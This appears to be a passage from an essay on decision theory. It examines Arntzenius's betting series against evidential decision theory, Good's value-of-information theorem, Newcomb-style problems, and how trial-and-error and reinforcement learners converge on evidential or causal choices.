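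Suppose an agent can either choose now among acts A, or first learn which of several results e is true and then choose. If she chooses now, she gets the value of the act that is best on average:

$$\max_{A} \sum_{e} \sum_{K} P(K)\, P(e \mid K)\, u(A \,\&\, K)$$

If she learns the result first, she can pick the best act for each result separately:

$$\sum_{e} \max_{A} \sum_{K} P(K)\, P(e \mid K)\, u(A \,\&\, K)$$

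The two expressions differ only in whether she maximises before or after adding up the results. Choosing the best act for each result can't do worse than choosing one act for all of them, because she could choose the same act every time. The second expression is therefore at least as large as the first, and strictly larger if no single act is best for every result she might learn.

The theorem holds for the ordinary tipster. His tips raise Mary's average by 40 cents a game, from $0.70 to $1.10.

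In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the proof's assumptions. Getting the information must not change the situation, as it does when a man checks that his only match is dry by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that she will condition on what she learns and then choose the best act. A compulsive loser who learns correctly but then picks the worst option would do better to stay ignorant. Mary meets both requirements. But the proof also weights the causal situations by their *unconditional* probabilities, P(K), and Skyrms points out that the theorem fails for EDT.

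We can see the exact step that fails by rewriting the proof with evidential values. The value of choosing now becomes

$$\max_{A} \sum_{e} P(e \mid A)\, V(A \,\&\, e)$$

The probabilities of the results now change with the act, so each act has its own set of weights, and the argument that she could always choose the same act no longer works. If P(e | A) = P(e) for every act and every result, which is the independence condition from the beginning of the section, the weights are the same again and Good's proof works.

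Ignoring the condition gives absurd results. Suppose Mary expects to back the Yankees, and so gives a probability of 0.9 to hearing "you will win". She then reasons, as Good does, that she will choose the best bet after each announcement, so listening is worth 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × (−$1) = $1.70 a game. But even a bettor who knew every result in advance would make only $1.10 a game. Once Mary takes into account that she will back the Red Sox, the probability of "you will win" falls to 0.1, and the value of listening falls to −$0.70.

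Hosiasson's version, published in 1931, makes the contrast with Mary especially sharp, because she too considered a long run of repeated bets. One of her arguments, as Torsell reports it, is that if the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies, having more information can't reduce her winnings. Mary's probabilities match the frequencies as well. She is never wrong about how often a bet of a given kind wins after a given announcement, and the information still makes her poorer, because what she hears depends on how she is going to bet. (The failure isn't due to the certainty of the announcements either. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to information that the agent is less than certain of.)

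Skyrms argues that the theorem, in its most general form, holds under CDT, even when a causal situation leaves the outcome to chance. It is enough that the information is really free and bears on the outcomes only through the agent's credences in the causal situations.

Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false as a general claim about rationality, and that the right advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. On their view, looking first is rational if and only if it does this. Mary therefore has no reason to listen, because she backs the Red Sox whichever announcement she hears, but the tipster's information would make her bet depend on who is going to win.

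This seems to explain well why the announcements don't help Mary, but it less easily explains why they hurt her. If someone will do the same thing whatever she learns, we would expect her to do it without learning anything, but Mary acts differently when there are no announcements.

### Paying not to know

How much would Mary pay for silence? Wells adds this option to the betting series: before the first game, she can pay a fee to keep the predictor quiet throughout. If she pays, she will back the Yankees and average $0.70 a game. If she doesn't, she will back the Red Sox and average −$0.70. She should therefore pay anything up to $1.40 a game, or $140 for a series of 100. (Wells argues that a causal bettor who understands himself would pay as well, which complicates any comparison between the two.)

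As the predictor becomes less reliable, the value of silence to Mary drops all at once. If the predictor is right more than about 94.6% of the time, silence is worth the full $1.40. If it is right less often than that, but still more than half the time, silence is worth nothing because Mary bets on the Yankees anyway. The predictor's information never improves her bets.

The sums are much larger in a variant of Newcomb's problem. Skyrms imagines that the experimenter offers the agent a free look under the opaque box before she chooses, and warns her that the predictions are just as accurate for people who receive this offer. An evidential agent will refuse. She knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes, because that gets her $1,000 rather than nothing if the opaque box is empty, and $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if it is full. But taking both is strong evidence that the opaque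 box is empty. If she doesn't look, she will take only the opaque box, which is strong evidence that it is full.

In Wells's version, which he calls Viewcomb, looking is free and *not* looking costs money. With a predictor that is 90% reliable, she expects $900,000 if she stays ignorant and takes one box, and $101,000 if she looks and takes both. So she will pay up to $799,000 to avoid seeing into the box. For a predictor with reliability r, the most she will pay is

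(2r − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

which comes to $999,000 for a perfect predictor and $1,000 for one that is right 50.1% of the time.

Violating Good's theorem costs the evidential agent much more here than in the betting series, but it is a weaker argument against EDT. Wells observes that she is still richer on average than a causal agent who looks and takes both boxes, even after paying a fee below the maximum. The richest agents look into the box and still take only that box, which the predictor has usually filled. Both EDT and CDT count this choice as irrational, since these agents can see the other $1,000 and leave it behind.

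Isaacs and Levinstein, who think that EDT is mistaken, don't find paying for ignorance especially damning either. In their version, the agent pays $1 to protect herself against a later choice that she already regards as bad, not to spare her feelings. If she could commit herself to taking one box whatever she saw, she would save the dollar. Mary likewise would have no use for silence if she could commit herself to backing the Yankees.

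## Can an evidential agent learn from her past losses?

Suppose Mary can't avoid hearing the announcements and has no way to commit herself. She places her bets, loses about 70 cents a game, and keeps a record. Most people who lost money this steadily would eventually change what they were doing. Mary might learn three things from her record: how often each team wins, how the bets do after each announcement, and that her rule for choosing is bad.

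### What Mary already knew

After 100 games the Yankees have won about 90, as Mary expected, so she has no reason to revise her estimate of their winning rate. With a perfect predictor, revising it wouldn't matter anyway, because she doesn't use that rate in her calculations.

The Yankees' win rate does affect what EDT recommends if the predictor is fallible. Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time. By the calculation that gave the 94.6% threshold, EDT then recommends betting on the Red Sox only if the Yankees win less than about 90.7% of their games. If Mary starts with an estimate of 90% and the Yankees are really winning 93%, a long enough record will raise her estimate past 90.7%, and she will switch to the Yankees and start making money. An evidential agent can therefore learn to avoid losses that come from a wrong estimate, but Arntzenius gives Mary the right estimate from the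 start.

Her record of the bets is just as unsurprising. She made $2 on each of the 10 bets she placed after "you will win" and lost $1 on each of the 90 she placed after "you will lose". Those are the values she calculated before the first game.

But the Yankees won all 90 games that followed "you will lose". If Mary expects to keep betting as she has, she is almost certain whenever she hears those words that the Yankees will win, and she still bets against them. To evaluate a bet on the Yankees, EDT uses the probability that they win *given that she backs them*, and she has never backed them.

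She can't simply exploit the pattern either, because it would break down as soon as she relied on it. If she started betting against the announcements, she would become the bettor Leong described, and the predictor would usually have nothing true to tell her.

The remaining thing Mary might revise is her rule, EDT. She has lost about $70, but she predicted this before the first game, so she learns nothing new from the loss. EDT is a rule for choosing, not a hypothesis about baseball that a run of results could make less probable, and she can follow it while fully believing that its followers lose money in this series. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, notes more generally that decision theories may seem untestable because nobody can test what would have happened if an agent had acted otherwise. Mary knows without such a test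 that she would have done better with the Yankees, but this doesn't change how she values either bet after the next announcement.

### Trying the other bet

Mary's record has a gap, because it contains no Yankees bets. She could fill it by rolling a ten-sided die before each game and backing the Yankees whenever it lands on 1. (The predictor foresees the die as well.) If everything happens at its expected rate, 1,000 games give her this record:

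| | Yankees bets | Red Sox bets |
|---|---|---|
| After "you will win" | 90 bets, average +$1 | 90 bets, average +$2 |
| After "you will lose" | 10 bets, average −$2 | 810 bets, average −$1 |
| All bets | 100 bets, average +$0.70 | 900 bets, average −$0.70 |

The Red Sox bets did better by $1 after either announcement, but the Yankees bets did better by $1.40 over all the games. This is Simpson's paradox again, but now both comparisons come from an experiment Mary ran herself, and she has to decide which one to act on.

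Medical researchers choose at random which patients get a drug, so that the two groups will tend to be alike in everything the drug doesn't affect. Mary's die balanced the games in the same way, since the Yankees won 90% of them in both columns. But it didn't balance the announcements, since "You will win" came before 90% of the Yankees bets and only 10% of the Red Sox bets. If the announcements had been independent of her bets, the die would have spread them evenly. A medical researcher who found such a large imbalance would suspect that what he had measured depended on the treatment, and he would be wary of sorting his patients by it before comparing them.

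If the announcer is an ordinary tipster who names the winning team, the die would show no imbalance, so Mary can safely sort her bets by what he says. She can therefore tell from a record containing both kinds of bet which kind of announcer she is dealing with.

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2021) argues that an agent must reflect on itself to do well on average across environments that can simulate it and respond to what it would do. Self-reflection may be necessary, but Mary does reflect on herself and still loses. She already understands that the announcements depend on her bets, and when she conditions on that too, she gets the same four values as before.

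Before an announcement, EDT does in a way leave room for the question of which comparison to use. Mary goes by the bottom row, and she would choose to ignore what she was about to hear if she could. After the announcement, her only options are the two bets, and she has to weigh them using everything she knows. If she has heard "you will lose", she knows that this game belongs in the middle row and that the bottom row also includes games of a different kind. An evidentialist can say that evidence ought to work this way, just as a patient who knows which illness she has shouldn't go by an average over all patients. The problem is that EDT gives the same advice whether or not the row depends on the choice.

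### A learner that only keeps averages

A simpler agent might do better, such as a trial-and-error learner with no beliefs about teams or predictors. It tracks the average payoff of each bet and places whichever bet has the higher average. Arntzenius doesn't discuss such a learner, but we can work out from his payoffs what it would do. Suppose it starts with 100 practice games in which it picks a team by tossing a coin.

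One version of the learner records each bet's average payoff separately for each announcement, giving it four averages. With a perfect predictor, the same bet after the same announcement always pays the same, so one trial of each combination is enough. The learner finds that after "you will win" the Yankees bet wins $1 and the Red Sox bet wins $2, and that after "you will lose" they lose $2 and $1 respectively. From then on it always bets on the Red Sox, and since every bet pays exactly its recorded average, the averages never change. On average, the learner broke even while it was choosing bets by coin toss, but it now loses $70 every 100 games.

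Further experiments wouldn't help the agent. If it occasionally bet on the Yankees at random, those would be its only profitable bets on average. But it would compare each one with the alternative under the same announcement, and the Yankees bet would look a dollar worse.

Another version of the agent ignores the announcements and tracks only her average winnings per bet on each team. After about 50 practice bets on each, the averages will be close to $0.70 for the Yankees and −$0.70 for the Red Sox. From then on she bets on the Yankees and makes about $70 every 100 games.

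(The practice games have to be random. A half-trained learner that sorted by announcement might back one team after "you will win" and the other after "you will lose", and the predictor would sometimes have nothing true to say.)

Ignoring information isn't a good policy in general. With the ordinary tipster, the learner that sorts makes $1.10 a game and the one that ignores him makes $0.70. A more elaborate learner could find out whether to sort by alternating between the two versions, 50 games at a time, tracking the average result for each, and then keeping the more successful one. In the betting series it would choose the version that ignores announcements, and with the tipster it would choose the version that sorts. This learner can discover from experience that a way of choosing is bad because it chooses between ways of choosing. Mary only ever chooses between two bets, so she couldn't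 learn this from her record.

These learners help explain Oesterheld's main result. He considers what psychologists call the *law of effect*, which is to do what has been followed by high rewards in past problems with a similar structure. He shows that an agent who learns this way ends up following EDT, and remarks that the proof is trivial. In the betting series, the values the agent learns depend on which past problems count as similar. If only games with the same announcement count, it learns Mary's values after an announcement. If all the games count, it learns her values before one. Both sets of values are evidential, but they lead to opposite bets.

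Others have studied learners that compare whole ways of choosing. Albert and Heiner (2003), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, imagine a population with two types of chooser, one that takes its own predictability into account and one that ignores it. Predictors can observe which type they have met. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, report that such work usually finds that a learner that assigns values directly to its policies will converge on the one with the highest evidential value.

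### A two-boxer's record

Causal theorists also do badly in Wells's repeated Newcomb problem. Casey, who takes both boxes, expects to find the opaque box empty in 90 of 100 months and full in the other 10, for a total of $10.1 million. Eva, who takes only the opaque box, expects $90 million.

Casey can't learn from his record to choose differently, any more than Mary can from her losses. Suppose he began with a credence of one half that the million was there. His record will bring that down to about 0.1, so he will expect less money. But this lowers the causal value of each option by the same $400,000, so taking both is still $1,000 better.

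The trial-and-error learner does change its choice if it tries both options. It finds that taking one box averages $900,000 and taking both averages $101,000, so it settles on one box. It can't sort its trials by what is in the opaque box because it doesn't see the contents until it has chosen. If the box were transparent, a learner that sorted by contents would find that taking both boxes paid $1,000 more whether the box was full or empty, and would take both.

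So a learner that sorts by everything it can observe makes the same choices as EDT in both problems. It makes a lot of money from the opaque boxes and loses money on baseball. Anyone who treats Mary's losses as evidence against her rule needs to explain why Casey's record isn't evidence against his. The causal theorist's explanation is that Casey rarely had the opportunity to take a million.

In a comment on Finnveden's forum post *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that we can't separate how an agent should choose from how it learned its model of the world. In a repeated Newcomb problem, she says, any reinforcement learner (an agent that learns from rewards) will learn to take one box. In the model it learns, taking one box *causes* the money to appear, because nothing in its experience distinguishes causing the money from merely indicating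 it.

Later in the thread, Kosoy adds that the agent's choice depends on the kind of predictor. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent will one-box, because this trains the predictor to fill the box. (A causal theorist who cared enough about later rounds could do the same.) If the predictor analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, Kosoy expects the agent to end up taking both boxes.

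### When the environment responds to the policy

Bell and colleagues analyse a closely related difference mathematically. In their setting, rewards can depend on the agent's *policy*, the probabilities with which it takes each act, as well as on the act it takes. In their example, a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, and other drivers don't know which days those are. Careful driving may then look well worth the lost time. Once other drivers know that the car is always careful, they cut in front of it, and its journeys become much slower than they were on the randomly chosen days.

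Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller payoffs, with 10 units in the opaque box if it is full and 5 in the transparent one. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. Taking one box therefore earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. A learner that takes one box 90% of the time will average 9 from one box and 14 from both, so it starts taking both more often. As it does, the predictor fills the opaque box less often and both averages fall, but the gap of 5 remains. If the learner settles, it settles on taking both boxes and earns 5 units a round, when always taking one box would have earned it 10.

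The learner in Wells's problem did better because the predictor there foresees each act, so the opaque box was usually empty when the learner took both. Here the predictor knows only how likely each act is, so it fails to foresee an occasional experiment with two boxes. In a footnote, Bell and colleagues point out that the more common version, where the predictor forecasts the act with a fixed accuracy, is an ordinary decision process for a learner. They find their own version more realistic for AI systems, which can randomise their acts even if others can read the probabilities from their code.

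Their main theorem concerns learners that estimate the value of each act. Suppose such a learner eventually almost always takes an act with the highest estimated value, and its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Then any policy it settles on must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every act the policy takes is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would get 15 instead of 10 by taking both.

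Bell and colleagues don't discuss the betting series, and their theorem doesn't strictly cover it, because Mary's predictor foresees each bet. But ratifiability describes the two simple learners well. If a learner sorts its past results by announcement, always backing the Yankees is unstable, because after "you will win" its trial bets on the Red Sox pay a dollar more. Always backing the Red Sox is stable. If the learner doesn't sort its results, always backing the Yankees is stable and always backing the Red Sox is unstable.

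A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach it. In *Death in Damascus*, Death predicts your policy and goes to Damascus or Aleppo with the same probabilities as you do. You survive only if you go to the other city. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes whichever act looks better, except in a dwindling share of random trials, can't settle on this policy. Other learners choose an act with a probability that rises gradually with its estimated value. In an asymmetric version of the problem, where the ratifiable policy is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time, Bell and colleagues found in simulations that these learners reliably reached it as long as their randomness faded slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem in which such learners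 almost surely never settle on a policy.

The theorem applies to a simple kind of learner and shows which policies it can settle on, but not whether it will do well under them. It also assumes that the learner keeps its estimates accurate even for acts it has stopped taking, which normally means that it never stops experimenting. Without this assumption, any policy of always doing the same thing could persist, including taking one box, so a learner could end up richer by stopping its experiments early. Bell and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the value of whole policies would in principle avoid the problem, though they don't know how practical that would be.

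Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that evaluates whole policies. It uses *infra-Bayesianism*, an approach in which an agent can leave some probabilities unspecified and judge a policy by the worst result it allows for. In their Newcomb problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 at stake in the other, the best policy is to take one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and the agent does so. But they give it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so, as they say, "there is nothing to be learned" in this test. The agent does learn in another of their experiments, which has no predictor. They also say that EDT can misbehave in problems like Newcomb's, but they don't test an evidential agent.

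### Letting guarantees decide

Kosoy, who helped to develop infra-Bayesianism, had sketched in her comments how a learner of this general kind might avoid losses like Mary's. Her example is *XOR blackmail*. A blackmailer who is a perfect predictor writes to a homeowner only if either her house has termites or she will pay when she gets the letter, but not both. If she gets the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that the house has no termites, and not paying is conclusive evidence that it does. Under EDT she should therefore pay, although paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

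Suppose that termites come in 1% of rounds and do $1,000,000 of damage, and that the blackmailer wants $1,000. A homeowner who refuses to pay loses $10,000 a round on average. One who pays has termites just as often, but she also gets a letter in the 99% of rounds when she has none, which raises her average loss to $10,990. As in the betting series, a learner that sorted its rounds by whether a letter had arrived would never discover its mistake, because after a letter it would always lose $1,000 if it paid and $1,000,000 if it refused.

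Kosoy's learner considers hypotheses that each describe only part of the world, and in effect acts on the one that guarantees the best result. One hypothesis is that termites come in 1% of rounds whatever the agent does, which guarantees an average loss of no more than $10,000 if the agent refuses to pay. Another is that paying after a letter keeps termites away. Kosoy points out that this second hypothesis fits everything the agent observes, but it doesn't specify how often a letter will come, so it guarantees nothing better than a loss of $1,000,000. The learner therefore acts on the first hypothesis and refuses to pay.

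This works only if the 1% is the rate over all rounds. An agent who refuses will find termites after every letter, so the hypothesis looks clearly wrong if only those rounds are counted. In effect, the learner prefers the pooled record because the sorted one doesn't show how often each row will come up.

The same reasoning seems to carry over to Mary's bets. The Yankees win 90% of their games, so always backing them guarantees an average of $0.70. Backing the Red Sox makes $2 after "you will win" and loses $1 after "you will lose". Since every announcement might be "you will lose", this guarantees only −$1. Kosoy's learner would therefore back the Yankees. With the ordinary tipster it would follow his tips, because backing the team he names always makes at least $1. So it would ignore the announcements that depend on its bets and use the ones that don't, which EDT can't do once it has heard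 them. However, Kosoy gives only an informal argument, and her learner's caution can hurt its performance. In one of the experiments by Aryal and colleagues, a slot machine might hide a catastrophic loss, and their worst-case agent did much worse than ordinary learners when that danger was rare.

### If nobody remembers earlier rounds

Wells excludes all of this learning by having his agents forget every earlier round. They can't keep a record or run experiments, and they have no reason to choose one way now to influence later predictions. So it would be unfair to criticize Eva or Casey for never learning.

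Mary would back the Red Sox whether or not she forgot her past bets, but forgetting makes a large difference to the causal bettor. He reliably backs the Yankees only while he has no firm opinion about what he will bet, and if he can remember his bets, he will soon form one.

Suppose the bettor starts with a credence of one half that he will back the Yankees, and updates it by Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the probability of another Yankees bet after n in a row at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four such bets, this is 5/6. If he then hears "you will lose", his credence that he will back the Yankees and lose rises from about 8% to about 36%, and his credence that the Yankees will win drops from 90% to about 64%. He needs a credence of at least two thirds in a Yankees win to prefer them at these odds, so he backs the Red Sox. He would still back the Yankees after hearing "you will win", so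 if the Red Sox are going to win, either prediction would turn out false.

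## Is the comparison with a causal bettor fair?

Over 100 games, Mary loses about $70, while someone who always backs the Yankees makes about $70. Arntzenius's argument for CDT works only if a causal decision theorist would back the Yankees every time and the difference in winnings reflects how well each bettor chooses. Critics have challenged both assumptions and questioned whether the predictor could do what Arntzenius describes.

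### Can the announcements always be true?

Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent. One reason to suspect this is that a bettor who hears a forecast about herself might try to prove it wrong.

A similar worry comes up in discussions of whether someone could act now to bring about something in the past. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, recount an example that Michael Dummett published in 1954. A man finds that if he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it never contains a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying "Click!", even though the sender had already sealed the envelope. Price and Liu point out that if saying it cost him tuppence, he would face a version of Newcomb's problem, because he would save tuppence by keeping quiet whatever the envelope contained.

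Suppose the man opens an envelope, finds a bill, and then tries to say "Click!". Either he says it and the pattern breaks, or something always stops him. He can run this test only because he looked inside before speaking. Mary's predictor also gives her some information before she acts, so she might try to test its announcements the same way.

If it told her "you will back the Red Sox", she could easily prove it wrong by backing the Yankees. It is harder for her to falsify "you will lose", because she would have to back the winning team and she doesn't know which team that is. All she can do is plan how to respond to each announcement. There are four possible plans, and we can work out which announcements would come true under each:

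| Her plan | Yankees are going to win | Red Sox are going to win |
|---|---|---|
| Back the Yankees whatever she hears | only "win" comes true | only "lose" comes true |
| Back the Red Sox whatever she hears | only "lose" comes true | only "win" comes true |
| Yankees on "win", Red Sox on "lose" | either comes true | neither comes true |
| Red Sox on "win", Yankees on "lose" | neither comes true | either comes true |

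Leong's bettor backs the Red Sox when told "win" and the Yankees when told "lose", so neither announcement would come true in the 90 games that the Yankees win. If a bettor follows the opposite plan, neither announcement would come true in the 10 games that the Red Sox win. In the other 90, either announcement would come true, so the predictor could choose whether she made a dollar or lost one.

If the predictor could stay silent in these cases, its silence would reveal the winner. Leong's bettor could back the Yankees whenever she heard nothing, and make $90 from those games. In the remaining 10 games she would gain $20 if the predictor always said "win" and lose $20 if it always said "lose". Her total would be between $70 and $110, so by being ready to defy the predictor she would do at least as well as someone who ignored it. But Arntzenius's predictor makes an announcement before every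 game, which rules out such a bettor.

The predictor can always tell the truth only if the bettor's choice in each game doesn't depend on the announcement she hears. She may still switch teams between games, for instance by rolling a die, as long as the predictor foresees the roll. Mary meets this condition because EDT gives her the same advice after either announcement, so her losses are possible. The comparison is coherent only if the causal bettor meets the condition too.

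Mary also differs from Dummett's man in that his habit goes with fewer bills overall, whereas the Yankees win 90% of the games whichever team she backs. Price and Liu favour a view on which we count one thing as a cause of another because doing the first is a rational way to get the second. Someone who thinks it rational to take one box in order to get the million could then say that taking one box brings about the million, and CDT would recommend it too. By the same reasoning, backing the Red Sox after "you will lose" might count as bringing about a Yankees win. This is hard to accept, because backing the Red Sox throughout the series wouldn't give the Yankees any extra wins.

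### A causal bettor who knows himself

In his footnote, Arntzenius assumes that the causal bettor has no credences about which bet he will place. Wells asks what happens if the bettor is *reflective*, meaning that he knows he follows CDT and will continue to.

Call him Casey, and suppose that he hears "you will lose". He knows this is true, so he knows that the Yankees will win if he backs the Red Sox, and that the Red Sox will win if he backs the Yankees. His credence that the Yankees will win must therefore equal his credence that he will back the Red Sox. Let q be his credence, after the announcement, that he will back the Yankees. Then

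U(Yankees) = (1 − q) × $1 + q × (−$2) = 1 − 3q

U(Red Sox) = (1 − q) × (−$1) + q × $2 = 3q − 1

The Yankees bet is better only if q is below 1/3, that is, only if Casey's credence in a Yankees win is above 2/3. To complete the proof, Wells supposes that CDT recommends backing the Yankees. Casey is reflective, so he expects to follow this recommendation, and q is therefore high. But if q is high, the Yankees bet is worse, which contradicts the supposition. CDT therefore can't consistently recommend backing the Yankees after "you will lose".

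It can't consistently advise him to back the Red Sox either. If he were certain he would back them, q would be 0, so the Yankees bet would be worth $1 and the Red Sox bet −$1. Wells suggests that Casey might go back and forth forever, like someone choosing a city in Death in Damascus.

After "you will win", his credence in a Yankees win equals q instead of 1 − q. The table gives the causal values in dollars after each announcement:

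| Credence (q) that he will back the Yankees | After "win": Yankees, Red Sox | After "lose": Yankees, Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.70, 1.70 | 0.70, −0.70 |
| One third | −1.00, 1.00 | 0, 0 |
| Two thirds | 0, 0 | −1.00, 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.70, −0.70 | −1.70, 1.70 |

Whichever bet Casey is confident of placing looks better if he has heard that he will win, and worse if he has heard that he will lose. In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden call the idea that what you ought to do can depend on what you believe you will do *Decision Dependence*. Mary's calculations don't depend on what she believes she will do, because q doesn't appear in them.

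Casey, the causal bettor who makes $70, avoids this instability only because he has no firm opinion about which bet he will make. Let b be his credence, before the announcement, that he will back the Yankees. After "you will lose", the odds that he will back them are b to 9(1 − b), and he prefers the Yankees only if those odds are below 1 to 2, so b must be below 9/11, or about 82%. By the same calculation, b must be above 2/11, or about 18%, for him to prefer them after "you will win". So Casey backs the Yankees after both announcements, and makes his $70, only if he starts each round between 18% and 82% confident that he will back them, even though he does so every time.

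Some decision theorists, including Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, would not think this strange, because they deny that people should assign probabilities to acts they are still deciding about. If they are right, Arntzenius's footnote describes an ordinary deliberator.

Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, takes the opposite view. He thinks a causal decision theorist should act on her estimates only once they reflect all the freely available evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. A blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at her own face-down card ignores such evidence. Once Casey has been told "you will lose", his opinion about which bet he will make is also evidence of this kind, because it bears on which team will win. By Joyce's standard, he shouldn't rely only on the Yankees' 90% record. He should keep revising his opinion until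 neither bet looks better, which happens when q is one third and both bets have an expected value of zero.

Arntzenius proposes a similar theory later in the same article. To deal with Egan's case of Johnny and the button, he suggests that a rational agent finishes deliberating with credences about her own acts that she has no reason to revise. Johnny, for example, ends up roughly 10% confident that he will press. If Casey deliberates this way after hearing "you will lose", he ends up one third confident that he will back the Yankees. So the causal bettor who makes $70 is not the kind of rational agent that Arntzenius describes.

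If Casey's bets matched these credences, he would also sometimes leave the predictor with no true announcement to make. Suppose he always backs the Yankees after "you will win", but after "you will lose" he backs them only a third of the time, at random. Then in two thirds of the games that the Red Sox are going to win, he would back the Yankees if told "you will win" and the Red Sox if told "you will lose", so either announcement would be false. This would happen in about 7 of every 100 games.

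### Would the causal bettor pay for silence?

Wells uses Casey's unreliability to answer a revised version of the argument, in which both bettors can pay before the series to avoid hearing the announcements. Casey will pay a small fee, just as Mary does, because he can't count on himself to keep backing the Yankees once he hears the announcements. Both then back the Yankees, and Casey ends up no richer than Mary.

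This works for a small fee, but Casey may not be willing to pay as much as Mary. Suppose he expects to back the Red Sox in one game out of ten, whichever team wins. Silence would then be worth 14 cents a game to him and $1.40 to Mary. At a price of 50 cents a game, Mary would pay and average 20 cents after paying, while Casey would refuse and average 56 cents.

However, the figure of one game in ten is only an assumption. CDT's advice is unstable after "you will lose", so the theory doesn't determine how often a reflective follower would back the Red Sox. We can't use his average winnings to argue for the theory if the theory doesn't determine them. Wells avoided this problem by designing a case of his own, in which CDT gives the same advice whatever the agent expects to do.

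His objection weakens the betting series as an argument for CDT, but Mary still does $1.40 a game worse than anyone who always backs the Yankees, whether that person is a causal decision theorist who lacks self-knowledge or just someone who likes the Yankees. An evidentialist has to explain why her losses don't count against EDT.

### Which bets should we compare?

Ahmed and Price offer such an explanation, objecting that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong set of bets. As Wells presents the objection, we have to keep track of what the bettor knows. Before the announcement, Mary expects a Red Sox bet to do worse than a Yankees bet, but EDT doesn't recommend one. After the announcement, EDT does recommend a Red Sox bet, but by then she expects it to do better. EDT never recommends a bet that she expects at the time to do worse. It seems to do so only if we combine its recommendation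 after the announcement with the averages she expected before it.

On this view, we should compare only bets that people made with the same information. To see how much this matters, take 100 Yankees bets and 100 Red Sox bets, and sort them in three ways:

| Bets compared | Yankees bets, average | Red Sox bets, average | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bets | +$0.70 | −$0.70 | Yankees, by $1.40 |
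| After "you will win" | +$1 | +$2 | Red Sox, by $1 |
| After "you will lose" | −$2 | −$1 | Red Sox, by $1 |
| Games the Yankees won | +$1 | −$1 | Yankees, by $2 |
| Games the Red Sox won | −$2 | +$2 | Red Sox, by $4 |

When we sort the bets by winning team, Yankees bets lead in one row and Red Sox bets lead in the other, and a bettor doesn't know which row she is in. But both kinds of bettor have 90 bets in the row for Yankees wins and 10 in the row for Red Sox wins, so we can average the leads. Yankees bets come out ahead by 0.9 × $2 − 0.1 × $4 = $1.40, the same advantage as in the first row. We can't average the leads after the two announcements, because Yankees backers hear each announcement a different number of times than Red Sox backers do.

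An evidentialist sorts the bets by announcement, while a causal theorist sorts them by winner. Schwarz discusses this choice in a blog post about Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He reports Ahmed's view that a return is foreseeable in the relevant sense only if the agent can foresee it from her evidence when she chooses. Once Mary hears "you will win", the Red Sox bet has the better return that she can foresee.

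Schwarz grants that this is one meaning of "foreseeable", but asks why we should use it to judge a decision rule. Using it means evaluating a choice by the payoff the agent expects at that moment, with probabilities conditional on each act. EDT evaluates choices in the same way, so it is bound to pass.

Schwarz would rather compare people for whom everything relevant outside their control is the same. Otherwise we could make either theory look better just by giving its supporters better options. In Newcomb's problem, this means comparing people with the same amount in the opaque box, and among them the two-boxers get more money.

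He admits that he can't justify this standard without assuming something Ahmed would reject. He thinks Ahmed can't justify the evidential standard neutrally either, so he concludes that arguments from riches "always beg the question" in disputes between decision rules.

Schwarz seems to be right about which bet Mary should place after hearing an announcement. Each side can sort the bets in a way that makes its own advice look best. But before the series starts, Mary uses EDT to assign a value of $0.70 a game to always backing the Yankees and −$0.70 to always backing the Red Sox. These figures cover all bets, and she reaches them without assuming anything about causation. She can therefore foresee, by her own standard, that she will do worse than someone who sticks to the Yankees.

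The objection about which bets to compare answers the charge that EDT tells Mary to place a bet she expects to do worse, but not the charge that following EDT throughout the series will make her poorer than another way of betting that she already prefers. Wells accepts that, with the option to pay for silence, a version of Arntzenius's argument would succeed from this earlier point of view if a reflective causal bettor could count on always backing the Yankees. He rejects the argument because he thinks the causal bettor can't count on doing so.

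### When both theories lead to poverty

Arntzenius gives another example to show that riches aren't always a sign of good choices. It is a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. Box B always contains $1. Box A contains $10 if the predictor foresaw that she would take only A, and nothing otherwise.

According to both EDT and CDT, she should take both boxes whatever she sees, as should someone who looks in Viewcomb. People who follow either theory therefore find A empty and leave with $1, while the people Arntzenius calls insane take only A and leave with $10.

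Not everyone agrees that they choose badly. Schwarz notes that *functional decision theory*, a more recent rival to both EDT and CDT, recommends taking only one box here. Its defenders think that a person who sees a full box and a person who sees an empty one face relevantly the same choice, so comparing the two people's winnings is fair.

If we sort people by what they see, taking both boxes is a dollar better in each group. An evidentialist sorts people this way because they have the same information, and a causal theorist does so because they have the same opportunities. The two standards agree in this case, but not in the others:

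| | Compare everyone | Compare those with the same information | Compare those with the same opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box | one box is better | one box is better | both boxes are better |
| Transparent boxes | one box is better | both boxes are better | both boxes are better |
| Betting series | Yankees are better | Red Sox are better | Yankees are better |

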